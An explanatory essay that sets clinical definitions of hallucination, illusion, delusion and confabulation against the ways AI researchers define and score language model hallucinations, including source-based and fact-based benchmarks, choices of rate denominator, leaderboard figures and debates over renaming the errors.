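# Whether the clinical definition of hallucination should constrain how language model hallucinations are measured

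## What clinicians mean by hallucination, illusion, delusion and confabulation

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception-like experience that occurs without an appropriate external stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room or smelling burning when nothing is burning. Artificial intelligence researchers use the word for certain errors made by language models, the programs that produce text in products like ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a model may invent a court case, or put a figure in a summary when the original document doesn't contain it. Researchers have built many tests that count how often this happens, but the tests do not all count the same errors, and they can rank the same models in different orders.

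The clinical definition could constrain how researchers measure language model hallucinations by fixing the word itself, which errors a test counts, or how researchers design the test, or it could only limit what they may conclude from a score. Writers on the question hold roughly four positions. Some argue that a text model cannot hallucinate at all because it has no senses. Others would measure the errors as confabulation, the clinical term for false memories told in good faith. Many AI researchers treat hallucination as a technical term with its own rules. A few think that one can measure the core of the clinical idea, a report of something when no stimulus is there, without assuming that the machine perceives anything. All four positions depend on some idea of what clinicians mean, but clinicians agree with one another less than outsiders tend to suppose.

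### The wording in the manuals

Most psychiatric diagnosis follows one of two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the DSM, whose fifth edition (DSM-5) came out in 2013 and was followed by a text revision (DSM-5-TR) in 2022. The World Health Organization publishes the ICD, whose eleventh revision took effect on 1 January 2022.

DSM-5 describes hallucinations as "vivid and clear, with the full force and impact of normal perceptions", and outside voluntary control. Moritz, Borgmann and colleagues (2024) quote and dispute this wording in *Towards the DSM-6*. A second DSM-5 definition, which appears in *To be or not to be hallucinating*, a paper on sleep and hallucination, also requires the clarity and impact of a true perception, but adds that clinicians do not ordinarily use the word for what people see or hear while dreaming, falling asleep or waking up. The manual is not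 quite consistent on this point, since its description of narcolepsy includes "hypnagogic hallucinations", which occur at the onset of sleep.

ICD-11 defines hallucination more loosely than DSM-5. Langguth, Landgrebe and De Ridder (2025), in *Perceptual Disturbances and Disorders in the ICD-11*, give the definition as sensory perceptions of any kind "in the absence of the appropriate (external) stimulus". A hallucination can occur with or without insight, the recognition that an experience does not correspond to anything real. The perceptions need not be vivid, forceful or beyond the person's control. Hallucinations that occur while falling asleep or waking have their own codes among the other hallucinations. Even tinnitus would fit the ICD-11 description of auditory hallucination, which covers clicks and other noises as well as voices, although tinnitus has a separate code. A faint voice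 that a patient can partly silence is therefore a hallucination under ICD-11, but not on a strict reading of DSM-5.

### Slade and Bentall's three conditions

A research definition that makes the requirements explicit comes from the psychologists Peter Slade and Richard Bentall, in their 1988 book *Sensory Deception*. As Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves (2015), in *Hallucinations and related concepts*, report it, a hallucination is any perception-like experience that meets three conditions together:

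1. It occurs in the absence of an appropriate stimulus.
2. It has the full force and impact of the corresponding real perception.
3. The person cannot direct or control it at will.

The word "appropriate" matters in Condition 1 because people are always receiving some stimulation. A man who hears a voice in a quiet flat probably also hears the hum of the refrigerator, but there is nobody speaking, which is the kind of stimulus that normally gives rise to hearing a voice. Condition 2 excludes ordinary mental imagery, such as a half-remembered tune, and Condition 3 excludes imagery that is vivid but deliberate, such as an oboe part that a composer can run through in her head at will. Slade and Bentall thought that hallucinations arise when a person fails to tell whether something is real or imagined, so the imagined material itself could be quite ordinary.

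Conditions 2 and 3, which have close counterparts in DSM-5, have drawn most of the criticism. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Moritz and colleagues surveyed 136 specialists in schizophrenia. Of the 118 who answered the items on hallucination, 94 agreed that hallucinations may lack the full force of normal perception. Ninety-nine wanted the definition to include inner events that only partly resemble perception but that the person is convinced are real. Only 33 would have replaced the old definition outright with the new wording.

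The percentages are less firm than they look. The item about "full force" gave both partial control and incomplete perceptual quality as examples, so specialists who agreed with it may have doubted Condition 2, Condition 3 or both. None of the items was specifically about Condition 1. The team also recruited partly by publicising its own earlier article, which had argued for a new definition.

Patients' own descriptions also suggest that hallucinations don't always resemble ordinary perception. Rodríguez-Testal, Senín-Calderón and Moreno (2021), in *Hallucinations and Delusions as Low-Quality Attributions*, quote a woman who said of her voices, "They talk and talk, but not like you or me", and cite an estimate that around one in ten auditory hallucinations is inaudible. *Studying Hallucinations Within the NIMH RDoC Framework*, a paper that fits hallucinations into a US government scheme for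 mental health research, mentions rarer cases in which people report "pure meaning" reaching them. A strict definition can harm patients. According to Wilkinson, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking about hallucinations*, some people with psychosis have felt that their experiences lacked legitimacy because clinicians were looking for vivid hallucinations.

Clinicians can avoid this difficulty by recording force and control as matters of degree instead of using them as criteria for what counts as a hallucination. Telles-Correia and colleagues describe a clinical scale by Eric Chen and German Berrios with eleven dimensions, including vividness, voluntary control, insight and where in space the experience seems to come from. A patient can score low on vividness and still have a hallucination.

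### Perception, conviction or report

Psychiatrists have also disagreed about what a hallucination is. Jean-Étienne Dominique Esquirol, the French physician who brought the term into psychiatry in the early nineteenth century, wanted one word that covered all the senses, because doctors had until then spoken of "visions", which did not describe what patients heard. He wrote that a hallucinating patient has a "thorough conviction" of sensing something when nothing external is acting on the senses. In his account, the patient has a conviction but does not perceive anything. Memory and imagination supply an image, and a disordered mind makes it seem real, as in a dream.

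Telles-Correia and colleagues complain that writers often credit Esquirol with the formula "perception without an object", which is close to the opposite of his position. Rodríguez-Testal and colleagues still quote it as Esquirol's six years later.

The Italian psychiatrist Augusto Tamburini instead argued in 1881 that all hallucinations came from excitation of the brain centres that form images. On this theory, the content of a hallucination was unrelated to the patient's life, since random stimulation would not favour one voice over another. Henri Ey, a twentieth-century French psychiatrist, combined elements of both traditions. He held that a hallucination resembled a sensory experience, carried a conviction of its reality and lacked a real object. This suggests a disorder of perception, but Ey also held that hallucinations are secondary to false beliefs, which ties them to delusion and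 makes his view similar to Esquirol's.

In 1995, Berrios, a clinician and historian of psychiatry, defined hallucinations more broadly as "verbal reports of sensory experiences", with or without insight, that are "not vouchsafed by a relevant stimulus". This definition keeps Condition 1 and drops the other two. It also shifts attention from the patient's mind, which clinicians cannot inspect, to what the patient says. Laboratory tests of hallucination also depend on what people report.

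Berrios's shift to reports leaves it unclear whether the report is itself the hallucination or only evidence of an experience. The first reading implies that a malingerer who lies about hearing voices is hallucinating, which psychiatrists would not accept. On the second, the definition still depends on a private experience, as other definitions do, and only makes explicit how clinicians learn of it. The phrase "reports *of* sensory experiences" seems to favour the second reading. Anyone applying the definition to a machine that issues reports but may have no experiences has to choose between the two.

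### Insight and pseudohallucination

Two early memoirs shaped the debate over insight. In 1799 the Berlin bookseller Friedrich Nicolai published an account of apparitions he had seen while ill and knew were unreal. In 1821 a Frenchman named Berbiguier published *Les Farfadets* ("The Goblins"), about beings he firmly believed were real. Berbiguier became the model pathological case. The physician Brierre de Boismont classed Nicolai's apparitions as "hallucinations compatible with reason".

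Definitions still differ on this point. Those in ICD-11 and Berrios cover both men. The *Hallucinations* entry in MeSH, the vocabulary the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers, requires the person to regard the sensations as real. *Hallucinations*, a clinical guide by Barisas, Speed and Sedlak, likewise reserves "true hallucinations" for people who are convinced that what they perceive is real. By these last two definitions, Nicolai had no true hallucinations, and many neurological patients have none either. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a woman who fleetingly sees a figure in a white cloak, knows that it is not real and attributes it to an old brain injury.

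Psychiatrists tried the word "pseudohallucination" for such cases but never agreed on what it meant. The German psychiatrist Friedrich Wilhelm Hagen seems to have introduced it in 1868. Karl Jaspers, whose account became the most widespread, used it for experiences that lack the solidity of perception, seem to take place inside the mind and can often be controlled at will. Eugen Bleuler instead used it for perceptions that are fully clear and have a normal place in the outside world, but that the patient recognises as false. If a woman sees a sharply detailed stranger by the window and knows that nobody is there, Bleuler would call this a pseudohallucination and Jaspers would call it a hallucination. A man who hears a soundless inner voice and is certain that it belongs to a demon has a pseudohallucination by Jaspers's definition but not by Bleuler's.

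*Occurrence and phenomenology of hallucinations in the general population*, a large online survey, has no item on pseudohallucinations because the term has had so many meanings. The American Psychiatric Association mentioned the concept in DSM-IV, under conversion disorder, but left it out of DSM-5. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute its decline partly to the finding that whether a voice seems to come from inside or outside the head was related to neither the patient's diagnosis nor the severity of the illness.

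The better-supported practice, then, is to record insight as a feature of a hallucination and not to use it as a test of whether one occurred. Moritz and colleagues propose a limited exception. If the definition includes experiences without full perceptual force, they would use the person's conviction that the experience came from outside the self to distinguish it from an intrusive thought or a tune stuck in the head.

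### Four patients

A man who hears a voice telling him to leave when he is alone in a silent room is having a hallucination. A woman who mistakes a coat on a hook for a stranger in a dim hallway is experiencing an illusion. A retired teacher who is wrongly certain that the neighbours are plotting to drive him out has a delusion. A patient with amnesia who is asked about her day and describes a lunch with her sister that never happened is confabulating.

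The voice is a hallucination. The man's perception is at fault, because he hears speech when nobody is speaking.

The stranger the woman sees in the hallway is an illusion, a misperception of something that is present. Esquirol wrote that illusions deceive people about the qualities and causes of "impressions actually received" (quoted in Engelhardt, Sudo and colleagues, 2020, *Neuropsychiatric symptoms in brain diseases*), and later definitions are similar. The ICD-11 examples are hearing voices in the sound of running water and seeing figures in shadows. *Visual Hallucinations in Serotonergic Psychedelics and Lewy Body Diseases* (Heller, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the psychiatrist Jan Dirk Blom's example that seeing a person sitting in an empty chair is a hallucination, while mistaking the chair for a crouching person is an illusion.

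In practice, hallucinations and illusions are not always easy to tell apart. Dolcini (2025), in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, observes that patients who sometimes see things that are not there may at other times see real things incorrectly, and that particular features of the surroundings can trigger a hallucination. Seeing a face in a curtain or a cloud (pareidolia) begins with a real stimulus, but the stimulus contributes very little to the face the person sees.

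How clinicians separate hallucinations from illusions also affects the rates they report. Researchers who study Lewy body diseases, a group that includes Parkinson's disease, use a category called "minor hallucinations" that can include pareidolia and mistaken identifications as well as fleeting figures at the edge of vision. Heller and colleagues cite a rate of 42% among newly diagnosed patients. A clinic that didn't count illusions would probably report a lower rate, even if its patients saw the same things.

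The teacher has a delusion because of what he believes, and his sight and hearing may be normal. *Understanding delusions* (Kiran and Chaudhury, 2009) defines a delusion as a clearly false belief, held firmly whatever the evidence, that the person's culture, religion or intelligence does not explain. Kiran and Chaudhury report that Jaspers was dissatisfied with definitions of this sort. He listed three outward marks of delusion (extraordinary conviction, resistance to counter-argument and impossible content) but thought them superficial. Kiran and Chaudhury illustrate the weakness with two opposed politicians who are certain of their own views, won't change their minds and find each other's views absurd, although neither is deluded.

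A belief can also be true and still be a delusion. Jaspers gave the example of a pathologically jealous husband whose wife really is having an affair. The husband is right, but for the wrong reasons, so he is still deluded. Likewise, if the neighbours really have been meeting about the teacher, but his certainty rests on the number plates of passing cars, his belief is still a delusion. Jaspers looked instead at where a belief comes from. A "delusion proper" comes as a direct experience of meaning that nothing else in the person's life makes understandable, whereas a "delusion-like" idea develops understandably from something else, such as a mood or a false perception. The man in the silent room could easily develop a delusion-like idea by concluding that somebody is beaming the voice through the wall.

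Hallucination and delusion can be hard to distinguish even within a single report. Rodríguez-Testal and colleagues consider a patient who says he hears the voice of God. He may hear a voice, but it is unclear what about the sound identifies it as God's. Another of their patients was completely sure she had at last seen her husband's mistress, though she explained that an umbrella had hidden the woman's face and that she did not know who the woman was. The researchers conclude that the contrast between perception and thought is too crude, and propose treating both symptoms as attributions that people make about themselves and their surroundings. Diagnostic manuals separate the two, which works for most purposes, but a clinician who hears only "I saw her" cannot always tell which symptom the patient is describing.

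The lunch is a confabulation, which is a failure of memory. A person who confabulates gives a false account of the past, or sometimes of the wider world, without intending to deceive or realizing that anything is wrong. The account is usually coherent and often draws on real memories. For example, the patient may have had lunch with her sister ten years ago. People who confabulate tend to be confident, even when shown contrary evidence.

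Clinicians distinguish two kinds of confabulation. Provoked confabulation occurs in response to a question or during a memory test, and is common in amnesia and dementia. Spontaneous confabulation occurs without a cue. It is rarer and often accompanies both amnesia and frontal lobe damage. Some of these patients act on what they say, for example by setting off for a job they left decades ago. A well-known example of provoked confabulation occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows severe thiamine deficiency and often heavy drinking. Patients with it are prone to confabulate about events in their own lives, and also when the right answer to a question would be "I don't know".

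### How a language model produces text

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). An automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. Further training, often on human or automated ratings of its answers, makes the output more useful as conversation. A user then supplies a prompt, which may contain a source, meaning a document, image or recording that the user wants the model to work from. If the prompt is only a question, the model has only what training left in its internal numbers. The model uses the whole prompt to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw known as sampling, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, until a special token marks the end of the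 answer. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and each token drawn becomes part of the input for every token after it. The process is the same whether the next words match the source, something in the training text or neither.

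## How AI researchers define and score hallucination

### The word in computing

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" to describe something useful, a program's deliberate addition of detail that its input lacked. In 2000, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a method for "hallucinating" faces, which turns a small, blurred picture of a face into a larger, sharper one. The blurred picture does not record the line of an eyelid, so the program adds a likely one based on other faces. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word in computing to this work, although Eric Mjolsness had used it in a 1986 doctoral thesis. Other researchers applied the word to programs that filled gaps in photographs or made new images.

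The word became a criticism when researchers applied it to tasks in which the input was supposed to determine the output. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles observed that neural translation systems sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original. In 2018, Katherine Lee and colleagues used "hallucination" for translations that were "completely untethered from the source material", as *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) paraphrases it. That same year, image captioning researchers began to use the word for captions that named objects missing from the picture. A captioning model that adds a dog to an empty lawn is doing much the same thing as Baker and Kanade's program, but its addition is unwanted.

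In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues, who studied automatic summaries, divided hallucinations into two kinds that researchers still use. As Ji and colleagues define them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is a news passage reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccines have begun. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials contains an extrinsic one because the passage does not mention China, although the claim could well be true. Ji and colleagues even count a real email address that a model recites from its training data as a hallucination if the address does not appear in the source.

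In clinical terms, the intrinsic kind looks more like an illusion. The year 2019 is in the passage, but the model gets it wrong, much as the woman in the dim hallway mistakes the coat for something else. The extrinsic kind comes closer to meeting Slade and Bentall's first condition, the absence of an appropriate stimulus, because nothing in the passage corresponds to the claim about China. A single hallucination rate that counts both kinds therefore combines errors that a psychiatrist would distinguish.

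Researchers also treat different things as the source depending on the task. For a summary, it is the article. For a program that writes match reports from tables of basketball results, it is the table. For a chatbot, it may be the conversation so far, sometimes with background documents. Ji and colleagues found that in question answering, researchers mostly treated knowledge of the world as the source. In translation, most researchers reserved the word "hallucination" for output with no connection to the original. A wrong date would therefore be a hallucination in a summary, but probably only a mistake in a translation.

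Faithfulness means agreement with the source, and factuality means agreement with the facts. Maynez and colleagues distinguished the two by taking "fact" to mean knowledge of the world. Another group working on summaries that year took it to mean whatever the source contained, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Ji and colleagues follow Maynez. They define hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which in 2022 they considered the most inclusive and standard definition in their field.

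### Why Ji and colleagues kept the clinical word

Ji and colleagues are unusual in explaining why a clinical word suits an error in text. They quote Blom's definition of a hallucination as a percept that a waking person has "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus from the extracorporeal world", and shorten it to "an unreal perception that feels real". They argue that unfaithful text is similar because it reads fluently and naturally and seems to rest on some real context. Readers can't easily tell it from accurate text, just as a hallucination is hard to tell from other perceptions.

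The comparison is looser than it first appears. A clinical hallucination feels real to the person who has it, whereas in Ji and colleagues' version the model produces the text and the reader is misled. The shortened definition also drops the missing stimulus, the part of Blom's wording that would apply most easily to a machine, and keeps the part about how things feel. The comparison plays no part in how Ji and colleagues classify errors. Their working definition mentions neither perception nor wakefulness, and it would pick out the same errors if they had called them "unfaithful output". They gave a reason for borrowing the name, but they did not claim that the clinical definition should decide what researchers count.

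Chatbots then brought in a different sense, because their users often ask questions without supplying a source that the answer could contradict. When Meta released its BlenderBot 2 chatbot in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations and defined them as "confident statements that are not true". In May 2023 OpenAI described "a tendency to invent facts in moments of uncertainty". Neither phrase refers to a source. One mentions confidence and the other uncertainty, but they are compatible, because a model can state something without hedging even when it spread probability over many alternatives.

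### Scores that check output against a source

A source-based score counts output that the source does not support, even if it is true. The tester gives the model a source and a task, such as summarising a news article. In the most detailed tests, the tester then breaks the output into separate claims. For example, "Scientists sequenced the DNA of Ebola, and the regulator approved a vaccine in 2021" contains two claims. A judge compares each claim with the source and marks it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The tester then counts the claims marked as contradicted or not mentioned.

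Many tests skip the second step and check only whether the output as a whole contains a hallucination. This changes the measured rate a great deal. Suppose a model writes ten summaries of ten claims each, and five of the summaries each contain one unsupported claim. Half of the summaries contain a hallucination, but only 5% of the claims are hallucinations. Either figure could appear in a headline as the model's hallucination rate.

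People may judge whether a model's output contains hallucinations. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, screened 12,418 papers from the main language-processing conferences and journals and examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Nearly half of the evaluations concerned summaries. In 28 evaluations the judges sorted outputs into categories, such as "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated". In 14 they used a rating scale, and in 12 they marked the exact words at fault. In most evaluations the judges checked the output against the source. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and in another 11 it was unclear what the judges had checked the output against.

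Researchers generally treat human judgement as the standard that automatic methods should match, but Schmidtová and colleagues give reasons for caution. Five of the evaluations came without any definition of hallucination, and only six gave examples of what to mark. Examples matter because many cases are borderline. If an article reports that clinical trials have begun, and the summary says scientists are "testing the vaccine on volunteers", one judge may accept this as a fair inference and another may mark it as unsupported. Researchers usually check human judgements by having several people judge the same outputs and reporting how often they agree. Agreement was high in 20 evaluations, medium in 15 and low in two, while 27 gave no figure. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers whose judges disagreed chose not to report the level of agreement. If so, the published figures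 make human judges look more consistent than they are.

Human evaluation is also slow and expensive, so public rankings use software. The company Vectara has published a ranking of models by hallucination rate since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes two judges that Vectara built. The older one, HHEM, is a model trained to detect hallucinations. The newer one, FaithJudge, is a general language model that draws on a pool of examples in which people have marked the hallucinations. Vectara built it because existing detectors, including its own, had shown limitations. FaithJudge covers summaries, question answering and text written from data, all in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them.

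Vectara has since replaced the test documents too, saying that the originals had served their purpose, and now uses a larger and harder set. A model's rate on the old ranking therefore can't be compared with its rate on the new one. The change of judge has a similar effect, since a stricter judge will find more hallucinations in the same summaries.

A newer source-based test covers legal work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which also lists the company's other tests, describes a version of a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A panel of three judges grades each document a model produces against a list of criteria, and the test also checks the document against the source files for hallucinations. Work that meets every criterion but contains a "material" hallucination gets no credit. The score therefore depends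 on how serious a hallucination is, unlike a simple count of unsupported claims. An invented contract clause would presumably be material, but a wrong middle initial might not be.

### Scores that check answers against the facts

A fact-based score counts false output, whether or not a source supports it. The usual test is a set of closed-book questions, which the model must answer from training alone. The tester writes questions with short, known answers, and a judge, often another language model, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it right, wrong, partly right or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or replies that it does not know. There is little need to extract claims, because a good question calls for only one. Longer answers are harder to score because the tester has to split them into claims, as in a source-based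 test, and find a reliable reference for each.

Source-based and fact-based tests can score the same summary differently. If a news article gives the wrong year for a vaccine's approval and the model copies it, a fact-based test counts an error but a source-based test does not. If the model corrects the year, the source-based test counts a hallucination and the fact-based test does not. A model that relies heavily on what it learned in training could therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Anyone choosing the model that hallucinates least must first decide whether they want it to match the source or be factually correct when the two conflict.

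AA-Omniscience, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, is one of the main current fact-based tests. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis, an AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. This makes a large test affordable, but if a reference answer is wrong, the test would count a correct reply as a hallucination.

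In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, although the models had not got worse. Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained their models on them, but there is little sign that they did. Across the 86 models tested at the launch, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

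Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model gets right. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and does not penalise abstentions, so a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partly right answers and abstentions. The company describes this rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted that it didn't know.

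### Two models and one hundred questions

The choice of denominator for a hallucination rate can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models are asked the same 100 closed-book questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 80 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong | 30 | 18 |
| Abstained | 10 | 2 |
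| Wrong answers over all questions | 30% | 18% |
| Wrong answers over questions attempted | 33% | 18% |
| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly | 75% | 90% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 30 | 62 |

Model B hallucinates less by the first ratio (18% against 30%) but more by the third (90% against 75%), which is the one Artificial Analysis uses. The first ratio is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The third is how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't answer correctly. Model B answers more questions correctly, but it almost never abstains on the 20 it doesn't.

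The third ratio compares the models on different questions, because model A's score depends on the 40 it failed and model B's on the 20 it failed, which are probably harder. The ratio can also get worse when a model improves. If further training taught model B the answers to the two questions it had abstained on, it would get 82 right and 18 wrong, and its rate would rise from 90% to 100%, even though it gave no more false answers than before. The first ratio mixes how much a model knows with how it behaves when it doesn't know, so a model could have a low rate simply because the questions were easy. A model that abstained on every question would score a perfect 0% on both ratios.

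In results from late 2026 on version 1.1, a different model leads on each of the three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly (68 minus 46). It failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate would be close to 70%. About two thirds of its answers were right, but someone who saw only the hallucination rate might think that most were false. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score together imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon can't have got more than about half of the questions right, or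 its net score would have been among the top three. It has the lowest hallucination rate because it abstains, or gives only a partial answer, on nearly everything that it can't answer correctly.

Which of these figures should be called the "hallucination rate" depends partly on what the word means. The Artificial Analysis ratio emphasises false answers given when "I don't know" would have been better, which is also when patients with Korsakoff's syndrome tend to confabulate. A simple error rate is closer to what most people would call unreliability. The clinical definition of hallucination gives no reason to prefer either figure, because clinicians don't normally measure a patient's hallucinations as a share of anything.

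### What the audits of usage found

Three groups of researchers have systematically reviewed how their colleagues use the word "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues ran the widest search, covering work published between January 2013 and October 2023 in fourteen databases. Of the 3,753 records they started with, 333 defined AI hallucination, and just over half of these concerned health or academic work. They found hardly any definitions published outside computer science before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

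Maleki and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent definition of hallucination, even within a single application. In translation alone, researchers had described hallucinations as fluent but irrelevant, fluent but inadequate, or abnormal and unrelated to the original. The definitions they collected also differ on what makes an output wrong. Some require the output to add information that is not in the input, others require it to be false, and one from 2023 counts output that is unfaithful to the training data. A model that accurately repeated a common myth from its training text would not be hallucinating by that last standard. One definition in a medical paper requires the model to believe falsely that its statement is correct, which is a version of the conviction that Esquirol thought essential.

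The figure of 333 overstates the number of separate ideas, because Maleki and colleagues included papers that only adopted a definition from another paper. They also had to narrow the search by hand, examining 89 of the roughly 17,000 results from Google Scholar alone. Neither limitation weakens the main finding much, since a larger sample is unlikely to have produced more agreement.

Maleki and colleagues also listed alternatives that other researchers had proposed, including "confabulation", "delusion", "fabrication", "factual errors", "stochastic parroting" (the repetition of patterns from training data without understanding) and "hasty generalisation". They objected that "confabulation" and "delusion" are also connected with mental illness, so they would not solve the problem of borrowing from psychiatry. They preferred "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalisation".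 "Fabrication" describes the output and the other two are theories of how it came about, so the three are not really alternatives to one another.

In 2024 Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues published a second audit, for which they reviewed 103 papers and surveyed 171 practitioners. They found that the share of papers that explicitly define hallucination had fallen steadily since 2021. About 40% of the practitioners preferred the word "fabrication". Authors may have felt less need to explain the term as it became more familiar, even though its meanings were multiplying.

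The most recent audit, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026), covered the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by definition. The largest group, 40%, counted any factual error, however confident or hesitant the model sounded. Another 35% counted only confident or plausible errors, 21% counted output unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted output that contradicted itself.

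These proportions are very different from those of Schmidtová and colleagues, who found that most human evaluations checked output against a source. The difference is probably due to the samples. Schmidtová and colleagues looked at human evaluations, almost half of them of summaries, where there is always a source to check. Kim and colleagues looked at papers devoted to hallucination, many of which concern questions that a model answers from training alone. Researchers in either tradition could reasonably say that theirs was the usual meaning.

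Kim and colleagues mainly examined whether researchers separate hallucination from uncertainty. By their count, only 23% of the papers did. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers, before telling them what the study was about. Twenty-three thought the two should be separated, but only four said they had done so in their own work. If the right answer is 1986, many published scores treat the reply "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1987" the same as a flat "1987", which most of these researchers would not want.

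The 35% combines papers whose definitions require confidence with papers whose definitions require only plausibility. Nearly everything a modern model writes is plausible in the sense of being fluent, so the share that strictly requires confidence could be smaller. The 23% is slightly too low because it leaves out papers that define hallucination by a source, at least three of which also treated uncertainty separately. The 23% also includes papers that acknowledged the distinction without applying it. The 24 volunteers are too few to represent the whole field, although a split of 23 to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

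The same authors also chose the features they thought most important for classifying hallucinations. Nineteen of the 24 picked whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 picked whether the error comes from training or from how the model generates its answer. Far fewer picked whether the task involved text or images. Kim and colleagues base their own classification, which borrows the term "confabulation", on the distinction between missing and misapplied knowledge. But whether a test checks answers against a source or against the facts, researchers can't tell from a count of wrong answers which kind of failure produced them.

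## The view that text models cannot hallucinate

Some critics, many of them doctors, would drop the word "hallucination" from tests of language models. They reason that a text model has no senses and therefore no perception-like experiences, so nothing it writes can be a hallucination. The Undark essay *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's bullshitting* (2023) made this argument and added that a language model also has no beliefs in the usual sense, whereas a person who hears voices may come to believe that they are messages from a higher power or a government agency.

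In the same year, Søren Østergaard, a professor of clinical medicine, and Kristoffer Nielbo, director of the Center for Humanities Computing at Aarhus University, made the argument to psychiatrists in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to the center's summary, *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they objected that the word "hallucination" is imprecise and may stigmatise patients. They proposed more specific labels, such as "non sequitur" (a conclusion that does not follow from what came before) and "hasty generalization" (a conclusion based on too few cases). They argued that such labels would help researchers understand how errors arise and so make the models more reliable.

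The word "hallucination" doesn't fit text models even under a looser clinical definition. Berrios defined hallucinations as verbal reports of sensory experiences, and a chatbot that invents a court case does not report seeing or hearing anything.

The case is strongest in medicine, where the two meanings can be confused. If a hospital uses a chatbot to draft notes about psychiatric patients, "the note contains a hallucination" could refer to the patient's symptom or to the software's mistake.

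However, the proposed labels are harder to apply than they look. A non sequitur needs premises, and an invented court case may have none. Calling the case a hasty generalization requires knowing that the model extrapolated from too few real cases, which the citation doesn't reveal. Østergaard and Nielbo began their search for alternatives by asking GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which may explain why they arrived at familiar names from logic textbooks.

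### From "confabulation" to "misinformation"

Other doctors agreed that the word should go but disagreed about its replacement. Teva Brender, a physician in San Francisco, had used "hallucination" in an article about what chatbots could do for medical practice. In August 2023, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a letter from the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton objecting to the word, along with Brender's reply. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes both. Thornton preferred "confabulation" because the errors are inventions that usually make logical sense, such as references to papers that don't exist. Brender agreed to abandon "hallucination" but thought "confabulation" had a similar fault. The clinical definition of confabulation rules out an intention to deceive, and he argued that any talk of intention implies goals and makes the software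 seem alive.

Brender's objection is weak as it stands. Saying that a stopped clock shows the wrong time without intending to deceive anyone does not imply that clocks have intentions. The part of the definition that implies a mind is "false memory".

A few weeks later, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, nevertheless gave up "AI confabulations" in favor of "AI misinformation". They thought people without technical knowledge would understand the new term, which also does not liken software to a living thing. Others, including Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, kept the clinical alternative, "confabulation".

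"Misinformation" suits a fact-based score, since both concern false statements, but it does not suit a source-based one. The summary that adds a Chinese vaccine trial to a news report may be correct, and a correct statement is not misinformation. A tester who took the new name literally would have to stop counting such additions, which source-based tests are meant to find.

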